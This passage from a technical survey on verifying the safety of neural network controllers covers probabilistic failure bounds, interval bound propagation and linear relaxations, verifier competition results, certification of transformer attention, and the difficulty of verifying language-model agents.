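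On the slippery frozen lake, the multi-step label is very strict. The first round adds cell 6, where every move may end in a hole. The second adds cell 10, because its only safe move, left, can slip into cell 6. Cell 9 follows, then cells 8 and 13, then cells 4 and 14. Only the top row and the goal are left. In each top-row cell, the only safe move is up, against the edge of the map. An agent that must avoid the holes with certainty can slide along the top row forever but can never reach the goal.

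With no limit on the number of moves, the best policies reach the goal in 14/17 of runs (about 82%) and fall into a hole in the rest. One of these policies makes a one-step-safe move in every cell except cell 6, where no such move exists. A network that follows this policy can pass the dominance test in every other safety-critical cell, but its agent still falls into a hole in about 18% of runs.

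Earlier analyses of aircraft controllers call a system unsafe if a collision is possible at all, so a risk of one in a billion gets the same label as a risk of 18% or 99%. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. When some risk is unavoidable, the verifier has to compute probabilities.

### How risk accumulates when the agent samples

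An agent that samples its actions from a softmax always runs some risk. Suppose the worst-case logit vectors prove that it picks an unsafe action with probability at most $p$ in every state. Whatever has happened so far, the next choice is then safe with probability at least $1-p$. Multiplying over $T$ steps gives

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe choice in } T \text{ steps}) \le 1 - (1-p)^T.$$

The choices need not be independent, because $p$ is a limit for every state, whatever the history. The table gives the bound for several values of $p$, along with the logit gap, $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, that guarantees $p$ for one safe and one unsafe action at temperature 1.

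| Limit $p$ per step | Logit gap needed | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 63% | over 99.99% | about 100% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 9.5% | 63% | about 100% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

If the risk of an unsafe action is bounded by one in a thousand per step, the bound over a thousand steps is about 63%. To keep the total risk over $T$ steps below a small number $q$, the logit gap must be about $\tau \ln (T/q)$, where $\tau$ is the softmax temperature, so a run ten times as long requires a gap $2.3\,\tau$ larger. No finite gap is enough for an endless run. Finite logit bounds also put a positive lower limit on the probability of an unsafe action, so an agent that keeps returning to safety-critical states will, with probability 1, eventually take an unsafe action.

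The bound can be far too pessimistic for a particular run, because it treats every step as safety-critical. The shortest route across the non-slippery lake has six moves, only four of which start next to a hole. With $p = 0.001$, an agent that stays on this route has at most a 0.4% chance of stepping into a hole. On the slippery lake, an unsafe move lands the agent in a hole only one time in three, or two times in three for some moves in cell 6.

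With multi-step labels, an unsafe choice can be even less likely to lead to an accident, since the agent may only have entered a region where an accident is possible. To calculate the chance of an accident, a verifier has to follow the agent through a model of its environment.

### Following blocks of states

Bacci and Parker did this in 2020 for greedy policies with faulty actuators. In their model, an action may fail to execute or may "stick" and execute twice, each with a known probability. Their program groups continuous states into boxes, computes which states can be reached from each box, and finds the highest probability of failure within a given number of steps.

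The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of steps. For seven steps of a pendulum task, the model had about 160,000 abstract states, and about 225,000 after refinement. The calculation took roughly 50 minutes.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) moves the randomness from the environment to the policy, so the agent samples its actions and the environment responds to each one deterministically. Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), describes the same method at greater length.

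The method starts with a block of states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and bounds each logit over the whole block by mixed-integer linear programming, which allows whole-number variables. Each ReLU unit with input $u$ and output $h$ gets a variable $d$ that is either 0 or 1, and the constraints

$$0 \le h - u \le M d, \qquad 0 \le h \le M(1-d),$$

where $M$ is larger than any value in the network. If $d = 0$, these force $h = u$. If $d = 1$, they force $h = 0$ and allow only inputs $u \le 0$. Together the two cases are exactly the ReLU function.

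The solver then finds the minimum and maximum of each logit by solving two optimisation problems per action. Because it tracks how the hidden units depend on the same inputs, it returns the exact range of each logit, whereas interval bound propagation gives looser bounds. However, Bacci found that this approach processed states orders of magnitude more slowly than the network analysis of the 2020 study.

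### An error in the printed probability bound

The next step turns the logit intervals into probability intervals. The formula given earlier calculates an action's highest probability from its own upper logit bound and the other actions' lower bounds, $\underline{z}_i$. But the 2022 paper and the thesis both print $1 - \underline{z}_i$ for the other actions.

This is more than a matter of notation. Suppose a safe action's logit lies in $[-3, -2]$ and an unsafe action's in $[-4, -3.5]$. At temperature 1 the unsafe action's probability can reach

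$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-3 - (-3.5)}} \approx 0.38.$$

The printed formula replaces $-3$ with $1 - (-3) = 4$ and returns about 0.0006, which is far below probabilities the network may produce. With other numbers, the formula returns a limit that is too high. If the safe logit lies in $[5, 6]$ and the unsafe one in $[0, 1]$, the correct limit is 0.018, but the formula returns 0.993.

The correct formula follows directly from writing softmax in terms of logit differences, as the documentation of LeanCert, a library of verified interval bounds, does. The error may well be only in the text and not in the program, whose code is public in phate09's repository *SafeDRL*. If the program used the printed formula, the published failure probabilities would not be guarantees, so anyone who wants to rely on them should first check which formula the code uses.

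### Solving for the worst case

The method builds an interval Markov decision process from the probability intervals. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the possible choices in each state and gives the exact probability of each next state. The interval version gives a lower and an upper probability instead. Here, the states are the blocks, and each block has one successor block per action.

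Let $V_k(B)$ be the highest probability of failure within $k$ steps from block $B$. It is 1 if $B$ contains a failure state. Otherwise $V_0(B) = 0$, and for $k \ge 1$

$$V_k(B) = \max_j\ \max_{p}\ \sum_a p_a\, V_{k-1}(B_{j,a}).$$

The method cuts $B$ into pieces indexed by $j$, and $B_{j,a}$ is the block that action $a$ leads to from piece $j$. The probabilities $p_a$ may take any values that lie within their intervals and add up to 1.

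For example, suppose a car brakes with probability between 0.90 and 0.97 and accelerates with probability between 0.03 and 0.10. After braking, its chance of a crash in the remaining steps is at most 0.02, and after accelerating it is at most 0.5. In the worst case, it accelerates as often as the intervals allow, so the bound is

$$0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.068.$$

The true failure probability can't exceed $V_k(B)$. The real state lies in one of the pieces, the real action probabilities lie in that piece's intervals, and the real next state lies in the successor block, so the bound follows by induction on the number of remaining steps.

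Separate intervals for each action still lose some information. If both unsafe actions in the earlier four-action example lead to failure, the solver computes a worst-case failure probability of 0.413, although the logit box allows at most 0.355.

### Splitting blocks

A large block may contain some states where the policy almost always brakes and others where it almost never does. The probability interval for braking is then close to $[0, 1]$, which is useless. The method therefore splits any block in which some action's interval is wider than a threshold $\phi$.

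To choose the cut, the program samples states from the block and runs the network on them. It tries each allowed direction and picks the direction and position that best separate states with a high probability of the action from those with a low one, measured by cross-entropy. Sampling also saves time, because if the sampled probabilities already differ by more than $\phi$, the block has to be split and the program can skip the slow optimisation. If they don't, the program still computes the proven interval before accepting the block.

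Uncertainty about the probability of a path can grow with each step. If each of two steps has a probability between 0.9 and 1, the interval for each is 0.1 wide, but the path has a probability between 0.81 and 1, an interval 0.19 wide. Bacci incorrectly writes that a threshold of $\phi$ per step keeps the uncertainty about a path of $k$ steps below $\phi^k$, which would be 0.01 in this example. This growth makes long horizons hard, as does the number of blocks.

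To keep that number down, the program can merge a new block into an earlier one that fully contains it. The resulting upper bound is still valid, but looser.

### Ball, car and pendulum

Bacci tested the method on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, following another car with a cruise controller, and pushing a pendulum to keep it upright. The table gives selected results, using the larger of two starting regions for the ball. Octagonal blocks can have diagonal edges as well as edges parallel to the axes.

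| Task | Steps | Threshold $\phi$ | Blocks | Merging | Failure probability at most | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | 0.1 | rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | 0.1 | rectangles | no | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | 0.1 | octagons | yes | 0.0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.5 | rectangles | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.5 | octagons | yes | 0.12 | 30 min |
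| Cruise control | 7 | 0.33 | rectangles | no | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.33 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | 0.5 | rectangles | no | 0.057 | 69 min |
| Pendulum | 7 | 0.5 | rectangles | no | none | stopped at 3 hours |

For the ball, turning off merging lowered the bound from 0.63 to 0.006, so nearly all of the apparent danger came from the approximation. Some rectangular blocks had grown so large that they contained most of the states the agent visited. If any part of such a block could lead to failure, the whole block counted as dangerous, and so did every block leading into it. The splitting rule did not split these blocks because it depends only on how much the action probabilities vary, not on how much the danger varies.

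Since a softmax policy can take any action, a bound of exactly zero would mean that no sequence of actions from that region can stop the ball within 20 steps. The printed 0.0 may instead be a small number rounded down.

Bacci also tried blocks with edges that follow the boundary between the policy's decisions. In one illustration, these blocks reduced the number needed from 450 to 25. In cruise control with merging at $\phi = 0.33$, however, they raised the bound from 0.084 with rectangles to 0.47, apparently because the bigger blocks absorbed more of their neighbours.

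Analyzing seven steps of cruise control took between half an hour and three hours on a four-core desktop computer, and the pendulum analysis reached no more than six steps. These horizons are too short for most uses, and the tasks have few variables.

### An aircraft controller over 40 seconds

Katz and colleagues reached a longer horizon for a greedy policy in a random environment. Their controller helps a pilot avoid another aircraft by advising them to climb, to descend, not to climb or not to descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advice, and each network has five hidden layers of 25 units. The inputs are the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. Failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

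The environment model moves in steps of one second. The other aircraft accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability. The pilot responds to advice one second late and, when it calls for a manoeuvre, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

The verifier divides the states into cells and uses ReluVal, a tool based on interval bounds, to find the set $A_c$ of actions that the network might choose somewhere in cell $c$. It then assumes the worst about both the choice and the outcome:

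$$V(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} V(c').$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th outcome of action $a$, and $C_i(c,a)$ is the set of cells that this outcome can reach from some point in $c$. All of $p_i$ goes to the most dangerous of these cells.

This assumption makes the bound useless when cells follow only the network's decision boundaries. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave a collision probability bound of 1.0, which any policy satisfies. The calculation could move probability into a slightly worse neighbouring cell at every step, and the effect accumulated over 40 steps. Katz and colleagues then split cells wherever the possible successors differed too much in danger. The bound fell to 0.0305 with 8.9 million cells and 0.0268 with 12 million. Bacci's experiments lacked this kind of splitting.

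For the full problem, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds out. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the other one is about 660 feet below. When both start in level flight, the upper bound is 0.0473. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

The bound stayed close to the estimates from simulation, so the remaining risk comes largely from the assumed pilot and aircraft behaviour rather than from looseness in the bound. A 6% chance of a near collision would be unacceptable in service, but it applies to the worst starting state and to a pilot who often does the opposite of what the system advises. The result holds only for that model of pilot behaviour. The analysis also exposed a mistake in the bounds used to generate the policy.

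### Runs without a time limit

The aircraft encounter ends after 40 seconds, but many controllers run indefinitely. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) introduced the first method for proving that a neural network controls such a system safely for unlimited time. The method covers deterministic policies. It follows blocks of states forward until every new block lies inside one it has already visited. If no visited block contains an unsafe state, the visited blocks form an invariant and the induction proof applies.

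This rarely works for a sampling agent. Every action has some probability in every state, so an invariant would have to contain the results of every action, including the worst. Bacci therefore considers the method highly unlikely to find one, and limits the analysis of sampled policies to a fixed number of steps.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) covers runs of unlimited length in an environment that responds at random. The policies are greedy, and the states consist of bounded integers. An action may have several possible effects, each with its own probabilities, and the analysis assumes the effect that is worst for the agent. Verification checks whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can exceed a chosen limit $p_u$.

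The method groups states by predicates, which are conditions such as $x + y \le 1$, rather than by boxes. Two states belong to the same group if they satisfy the same predicates. The verifier begins with a single predicate that separates unsafe states from the rest. It uses Marabou, the solver that Amir and colleagues applied to their robots, to find which groups the policy can reach from each group. Then it computes the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe group.

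If that probability is at most $p_u$, the policy meets the safety requirement. If it is higher, the verifier collects runs whose probabilities add up to more than $p_u$ and checks whether they can really occur. The environment may rule a run out, or the policy may choose a different action along the way. The runs may also all be possible, but only from different starting states, so their probabilities cannot be added. Each failed check supplies new predicates, and the verifier repeats the calculation with finer groups.

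Vinzent and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends and that both of its answers are correct, so it is sound and complete. It ends because there are finitely many states, so at worst every group contains just one. In practice, a computer may run out of time or memory long before that.

The tests covered 32 combinations of task and network. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The program adjusted $p_u$ automatically to bracket the true worst-case probability, and it finished 16 of the 32. For a network with 64 units per layer, trained to stack four blocks, it proved in about two hours that the probability of ever putting too many blocks on the table is between 0.17 and 0.19. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers finished only one of the same problems.

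None of these policies is close to safe. In ten of the 16 finished cases, the verifier proved a worst-case failure probability of at least 0.95. The lowest upper bound it proved for any policy was 0.19, and on a task in which a truck may drop packages, the upper bound never fell below 1. The method can now determine how dangerous a small greedy policy is over unlimited time, which is useful for rejecting bad policies. Proving that a policy fails less than once in a thousand runs would be a much stronger result, but the experiments include no such proof.

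For a sampling agent, an unlimited-time bound below 1 also depends on the environment. If there are finitely many states, such a bound requires the agent to have some chance of reaching a part of the environment from which no sequence of actions leads to danger. The goal in the frozen lake is such a place because the run ends there, but a robot that drives beside a pit for as long as it is switched on has no such place to reach.

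## Why the certificates weaken in deep networks

The tests in the preceding sections need intervals narrow enough to separate the safe and unsafe logits. This is feasible for the Frozen Lake policies, which have two hidden layers of 64 units, but it gets much harder with depth because each layer multiplies the excess width from the layers before it.

### How fast the intervals grow

A linear layer gives output $i$ the radius $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j$. To see how large this typically is, take a network with random weights, as at the start of training. Engineers often use He initialisation, which draws each weight of a unit with $n$ inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. The average absolute value of such a weight is $2/\sqrt{\pi n}$. If every input has radius $\epsilon$, the average output radius is

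$$n \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi n}}\,\epsilon \;=\; 2\sqrt{\frac{n}{\pi}}\,\epsilon \;\approx\; 1.13\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon,$$

or about $9.0\,\epsilon$ for 64 inputs.

ReLU then halves the average radius. Suppose two units have the same radius $r$ and centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$, which are equally likely because the weights are symmetric around zero. If $\mu \ge r$, ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and shrinks the second to the point 0. If $\mu < r$, the intervals become $[0, r+\mu]$ and $[0, r-\mu]$. In both cases the two lengths add up to $2r$, down from $4r$. A hidden layer of 64 units therefore multiplies the average radius by about 4.5.

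With 64 uncertain inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, the logits have an average radius of $4.5^2 \times 9.0\,\epsilon$, or about $184\,\epsilon$. With ten hidden layers, the average radius is about 30 million $\epsilon$.

The true change in a logit is far smaller than the intervals suggest. If the errors are too small to switch any ReLU unit on or off, the network is linear over the whole box, and the exact radius of a logit is $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute slopes. For He-initialised layers of 64 units, that sum averages at most about 9, whatever the depth. The intervals are therefore about 20 times too wide with two hidden layers and 3.5 million times too wide with ten. A single layer can amplify input errors by the full factor of 9, because some pattern of errors pushes a unit that far. The excess comes from the wrapping effect, which compounds from layer to layer.

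Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, call the exact radius divided by the IBP radius the "tightness" of the bounds. For two random linear layers with $d$ hidden units between them and no activation function, they prove that the ratio of the average radii is

$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{d\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)} \approx \frac{1.25}{\sqrt{d}},$$

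where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is 0.156 for 64 units and 0.056 for 500. They also prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth, and that ReLU improves it by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ in wide layers. Scaling all the weights down does not help, because it shrinks the exact radius and the IBP radius equally.

IBP's intervals remain too wide after ordinary training. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 to 0.007 in four-layer image classifiers trained on adversarial examples, which means the intervals were about 140 to 1,000 times too wide.

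### Extra growth when the weights vary

If each weight can also differ from its trained value by $\alpha$, Rump's rule gives output $i$ the radius

$$\sum_j \left( |W_{ij}|\, r_j + \alpha |h_j| + \alpha r_j \right).$$

The last term raises the growth factor of a linear layer from $1.13\sqrt{n}$ to $1.13\sqrt{n} + \alpha n$. The middle term adds new uncertainty at every layer, even when the input is known exactly.

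Suppose all 64 inputs are exactly 1 or −1, and $\alpha = 0.01$, about 6% of a typical weight. After two random hidden layers of 64 units, the logit intervals have a radius of about 17, although the logits are typically only about 1.4 in size. Reducing the radius to 0.45 would require weight intervals of ±0.0003. SafeAdapt's search does better than this uniform box because it gives each weight its own interval and its inputs are mostly zeros, which make most first-layer weights irrelevant.

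### What interval analysis cannot prove

Better network design cannot remove every failure. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius $\alpha$ below 1, there is a set of points, all at least 2 apart, that no such network can provably classify correctly within distance $\alpha$ of each point. The neighbourhoods do not overlap, so the classification task is consistent. The number of points required grows no faster than $1/\alpha$.

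*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for any continuous function and any tolerance, there is a network whose interval bounds match the function's true range on every box to within that tolerance. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that, for a network that is already fixed, interval bounds cannot prove some true statement about it. The two results are compatible because the theorem allows the network to be chosen to suit the function and the tolerance. However, it does not guarantee that training for reward will find such a network.

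Tight intervals also restrict what a network can compute. Mao and colleagues prove that for two linear layers the bounds are exact on every box only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them have the same sign. The network worked through by hand earlier breaks this rule, because $x_2$ raises the first logit through one hidden unit and lowers it through the other. With $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, the rule leaves only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ input-output signs free, or 127 of 4,096 when $d = 64$.

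### Linear relaxations

The main remedy is to keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If its input $u$ ranges from $\underline{u} < 0$ to $\overline{u} > 0$, then

$$\lambda u \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(u) \;\le\; \frac{\overline{u}\,(u - \underline{u})}{\overline{u} - \underline{u}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

CROWN works backwards from a logit, or the difference between two logits, to the inputs, replacing each ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound. Terms that depend on the same input can cancel before any interval enters the calculation.

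For $x$ between −1 and 1, the exact range of $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ is $[0, 1]$. IBP subtracts $[-1, 1]$ from $[0, 1]$ and gets $[-1, 2]$. Linear relaxation instead bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ above by the line $(x+1)/2$ and below by the line $\lambda x$. The upper line gives $z \le (1-x)/2 \le 1$, and the lower line with $\lambda = 1$ gives $z \ge 0$, so both bounds are exact. With $\lambda = 0$, the lower line gives only $z \ge -1$. α-CROWN tunes these lower slopes by gradient ascent.

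Setting the lines for a layer requires bounds on that layer's inputs, so CROWN repeats the backward pass for every hidden layer. Its computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth, while IBP's grows only in proportion to depth.

A change in brightness affects every pixel of an image together, but a box of intervals lets each pixel vary on its own. Xie and Alanwar used polynomials in shared variables to keep track of this dependence. They obtained some certificates for a classifier of handwritten digits under changes in brightness and contrast, where interval arithmetic gave none.

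### Splitting on neurons, and why exact answers are hard

Straight lines still lose precision wherever a ReLU is undecided, meaning it might be either on or off. A verifier can remove that loss by splitting the problem into two cases, $u \ge 0$ and $u \le 0$, because ReLU is linear in each. This is also branch and bound, but it splits on the state of a neuron, whereas the earlier method split the range of an input. It suits images, which have thousands of inputs. According to Mao and colleagues, only about 1% of the neurons in typical benchmark problems are undecided. With $k$ undecided neurons there can be $2^k$ cases, though good bounds settle most branches early.

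α,β-CROWN combines these ideas. The β part adds the conditions from each split to the linear bounds, with multipliers that the program also tunes. Further constraints, called cutting planes, link several neurons at once, and for small networks the tool can use a mixed-integer solver. Splitting on neurons helps less when the weights vary. Even after the verifier has decided every ReLU, the logits still contain products of unknown weights.

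Given unlimited time, such a search is exact for fixed ReLU networks, but no method is known that is always fast. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard when they introduced Reluplex in 2017. The idea is to encode a logic puzzle as a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false (1 or 0) for each variable so that every clause holds. The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes the unit

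$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3),$$

which returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable can detect values strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that always determined whether some input leaves all these units' penalties at zero would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do that in polynomial time.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

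NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. It also solved all 100 problems in a set built from 3-SAT puzzles.

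Two simpler entries show where the strength comes from. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. Agate, an early prototype, uses plain IBP and splits the inputs. (A bug spoiled Agate's counterexamples, which cost it all its points, but the table counts only proofs.)

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by Agate |
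|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 54 | 85 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 161 | 162 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 120 | 0 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 21 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 0 | did not enter |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 0 | did not enter |

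Plain intervals with input splitting beat linear relaxations without splitting on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs to split. The same interval method proved nothing on the malware and image classifiers that Agate attempted. The prototype was untuned, so these results are weak evidence of IBP's limits, but they fit the growth calculations.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On one set of traffic-sign networks with at most 1.7 million parameters, no tool proved any property, although α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty, which also depends on the input region, the margin between the outputs and how the network was trained.

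### Training for tight bounds

Engineers can also train the network so that simple bounds work. Mao and colleagues report the following results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. PGD is ordinary adversarial training, while the other methods all aim to make the network certifiable. IBP here means training on the IBP bounds alone.

| Training | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
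|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

IBP training made the intervals almost exact but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with PGD. IBP-R, which uses the interval bounds only as a mild penalty, achieved the highest certified accuracy. Its intervals are still about 30 times too wide, so it relies on a stronger verifier for the certificates. An engineer who wants to run only the plain dominance test needs much tighter intervals and would have to accept a greater loss of accuracy.

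Depth is a bigger obstacle than width. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers, but it kept rising as they widened the layers. For a policy, the corresponding drawback of tight bounds would be lower reward.

Verifiers can fail to decide some properties even when networks are trained for certification. Kaulen trained six such networks for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties, of which 2,994 remained undecided. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, one network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%, mainly because the share of undecided images rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

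### Replacing proven ranges with sampled ones

Linear relaxations are loose largely because the ranges used for the hidden units are too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which estimates narrower ranges by sampling. It runs the network on random inputs from the region, records the lowest and highest value of each hidden unit, and uses these ranges to draw the lines for CROWN or a similar method. PT-LiRPA gave probabilistic guarantees for input changes up to 3.62 times as large as those worst-case verifiers could certify, and up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those two earlier probabilistic methods could handle.

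In exchange, its final answer holds with a stated confidence of at least 99% rather than with certainty. A classical sampling result limits the fraction of inputs that can fall outside the sampled range, as it did for ε-ProVe's boxes, but not how far outside they fall. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli bound that distance using extreme value theory, a way of inferring a distribution's unseen extremes from the largest values in a sample.

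Random sampling can greatly underestimate the worst case in a wide layer. Take one unit with 64 inputs and He-initialised weights, and let each input error be uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The unit's value then has a standard deviation of about $0.82\,\epsilon$, but it can move as far as $9.0\,\epsilon$ from its centre, which is eleven standard deviations. Ten thousand random samples typically reach only about $3.1\,\epsilon$. If the errors come from a noisy sensor, larger deviations practically never occur, so the estimate is adequate. An attacker who chooses the errors, however, can set each one to $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to reach the full $9.0\,\epsilon$.

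### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add another difficulty. An attention head compares the current word with each earlier word by multiplying two vectors, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to average a third set of vectors. Every vector depends on the uncertain input, so the head multiplies uncertain numbers together several times per layer. The networks in the 2026 competition's main benchmark for vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The table of tools in the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues has one entry for transformers, marked as not ready for use on trained policies.

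Zhang and colleagues applied their polynomial method for attention to a much larger model, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. In the first layer, they certified which word a head attends to most in 70.2% of cases, compared with 52.3% for IBP and 43.5% for CROWN. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 72.7%. These proofs cover one early step of the computation, not the model's output.

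For later layers, the method replaces everything before the layer with a linear approximation. It estimates the error of that approximation from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but an estimate with a safety factor is not a proof. With this caveat, the largest model they certified is GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters:

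| Question | Their method | Limit set by attacks | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention in the second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in the second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

CROWN did worse than plain intervals here because its linear bounds on softmax grow very large when propagated backward through such wide layers. GPT-2 medium took about 45 minutes per input. For the full output of GPT-2 small, the method certified that the next token (a word fragment) scored higher than the other 19 of the top 20 in 45 of 50 cases, and higher than the rest of the vocabulary in 20 of 50.

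The perturbations are also tiny, shifting the vectors that represent the tokens by at most 0.002. Zhang and colleagues put shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 at 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. None of these certificates covers the replacement of a single word. The record may soon be broken, since Ladner and colleagues already cite a newer method, ZonoGPT, aimed at large GPT models.

### Contexts of any length

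An agent that reads text has a history that keeps growing, and most verifiers work on inputs of one fixed length. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* asks when intervals stay useful however long the history gets. The answer depends on how the network updates its memory. In Mamba and some similar models, each memory value follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1.$$

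Each value has its own nonnegative multiplier, so no terms can cancel and the update adds no excess width. If $a_t$ is always 0.9 and $u_t$ is uncertain by 0.01, the radius settles at $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$.

Networks that rotate their memory behave quite differently. One example in the paper multiplies a two-number memory by

$$0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

at each step. This rotates the memory by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%, so an input uncertainty of $\epsilon$ never moves the memory by more than $4.7\,\epsilon$. Yet the box grows by 20% per step because of the wrapping effect, and after 100 steps its radius is about 200 million $\epsilon$. Disks, which look the same after a rotation, avoid this growth. LSTMs, an older kind of network with memory, can fail too. The paper constructs one that forgets its past and reacts only slightly to small errors, yet its interval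 widens to at least 0.94 for any error above zero.

The resulting certificates cover any number of repetitions of a given passage before a document, even if each copy has different small errors. A certificate can also cover every context written with a chosen set of tokens, but in the tests this was informative mainly when the set contained a single token, and no informative certificate yet covers free text.

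### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads a history of text and acts by writing more text. It has too many possible states to list. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{4701}$ histories of 1,000 tokens. Text also has no natural counterpart to a box of sensor readings. A verifier can draw a box around each word and its synonyms, which covers every combination of substitutions at once, but these boxes don't cover a paraphrase with more words or a new instruction in the middle of the text.

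The actions are as much of a problem as the states. A command that deletes a folder consists of many tokens, and a harmless command may begin with the same ones. No single token is unsafe, so a dominance test on the next token has no unsafe token to compare with the safe ones. The label "unsafe" would have to apply to whole commands, and whether a command is unsafe depends on what the folder contains. For actions such as advising or persuading a person, nobody has a complete rule for which texts are unsafe.

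Developers can avoid part of this problem through the agent's design. If the agent has to choose among "approve", "refuse" and "ask a person", each represented by one token, the dominance test applies to those three logits. They would still need useful bounds on the network and a rule for when approval is unsafe.

### Bounding the large network or writing a small one

Researchers disagree about what these difficulties imply. Sceptics of verification point out that intervals become extremely wide even in tiny models on toy tasks, so they would be too wide to prove anything useful about a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Better bounds have to track dependences between intermediate values, and tracking all of them would take exponential time.

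Others answer that intervals are only the simplest kind of enclosure. Splitting and shared variables already give much tighter bounds, and AI theorem provers may find bounds for a particular network that no general algorithm would. They add that the large model can write a small program or controller for the task and prove that it meets the safety requirements, so nobody needs to bound the large model itself. A simple checker verifies the proof, and if the model cannot supply one, it is not allowed to act in a dangerous setting.

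Sceptics reply that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous use would be severely uncompetitive, because systems without proofs could do so much more.

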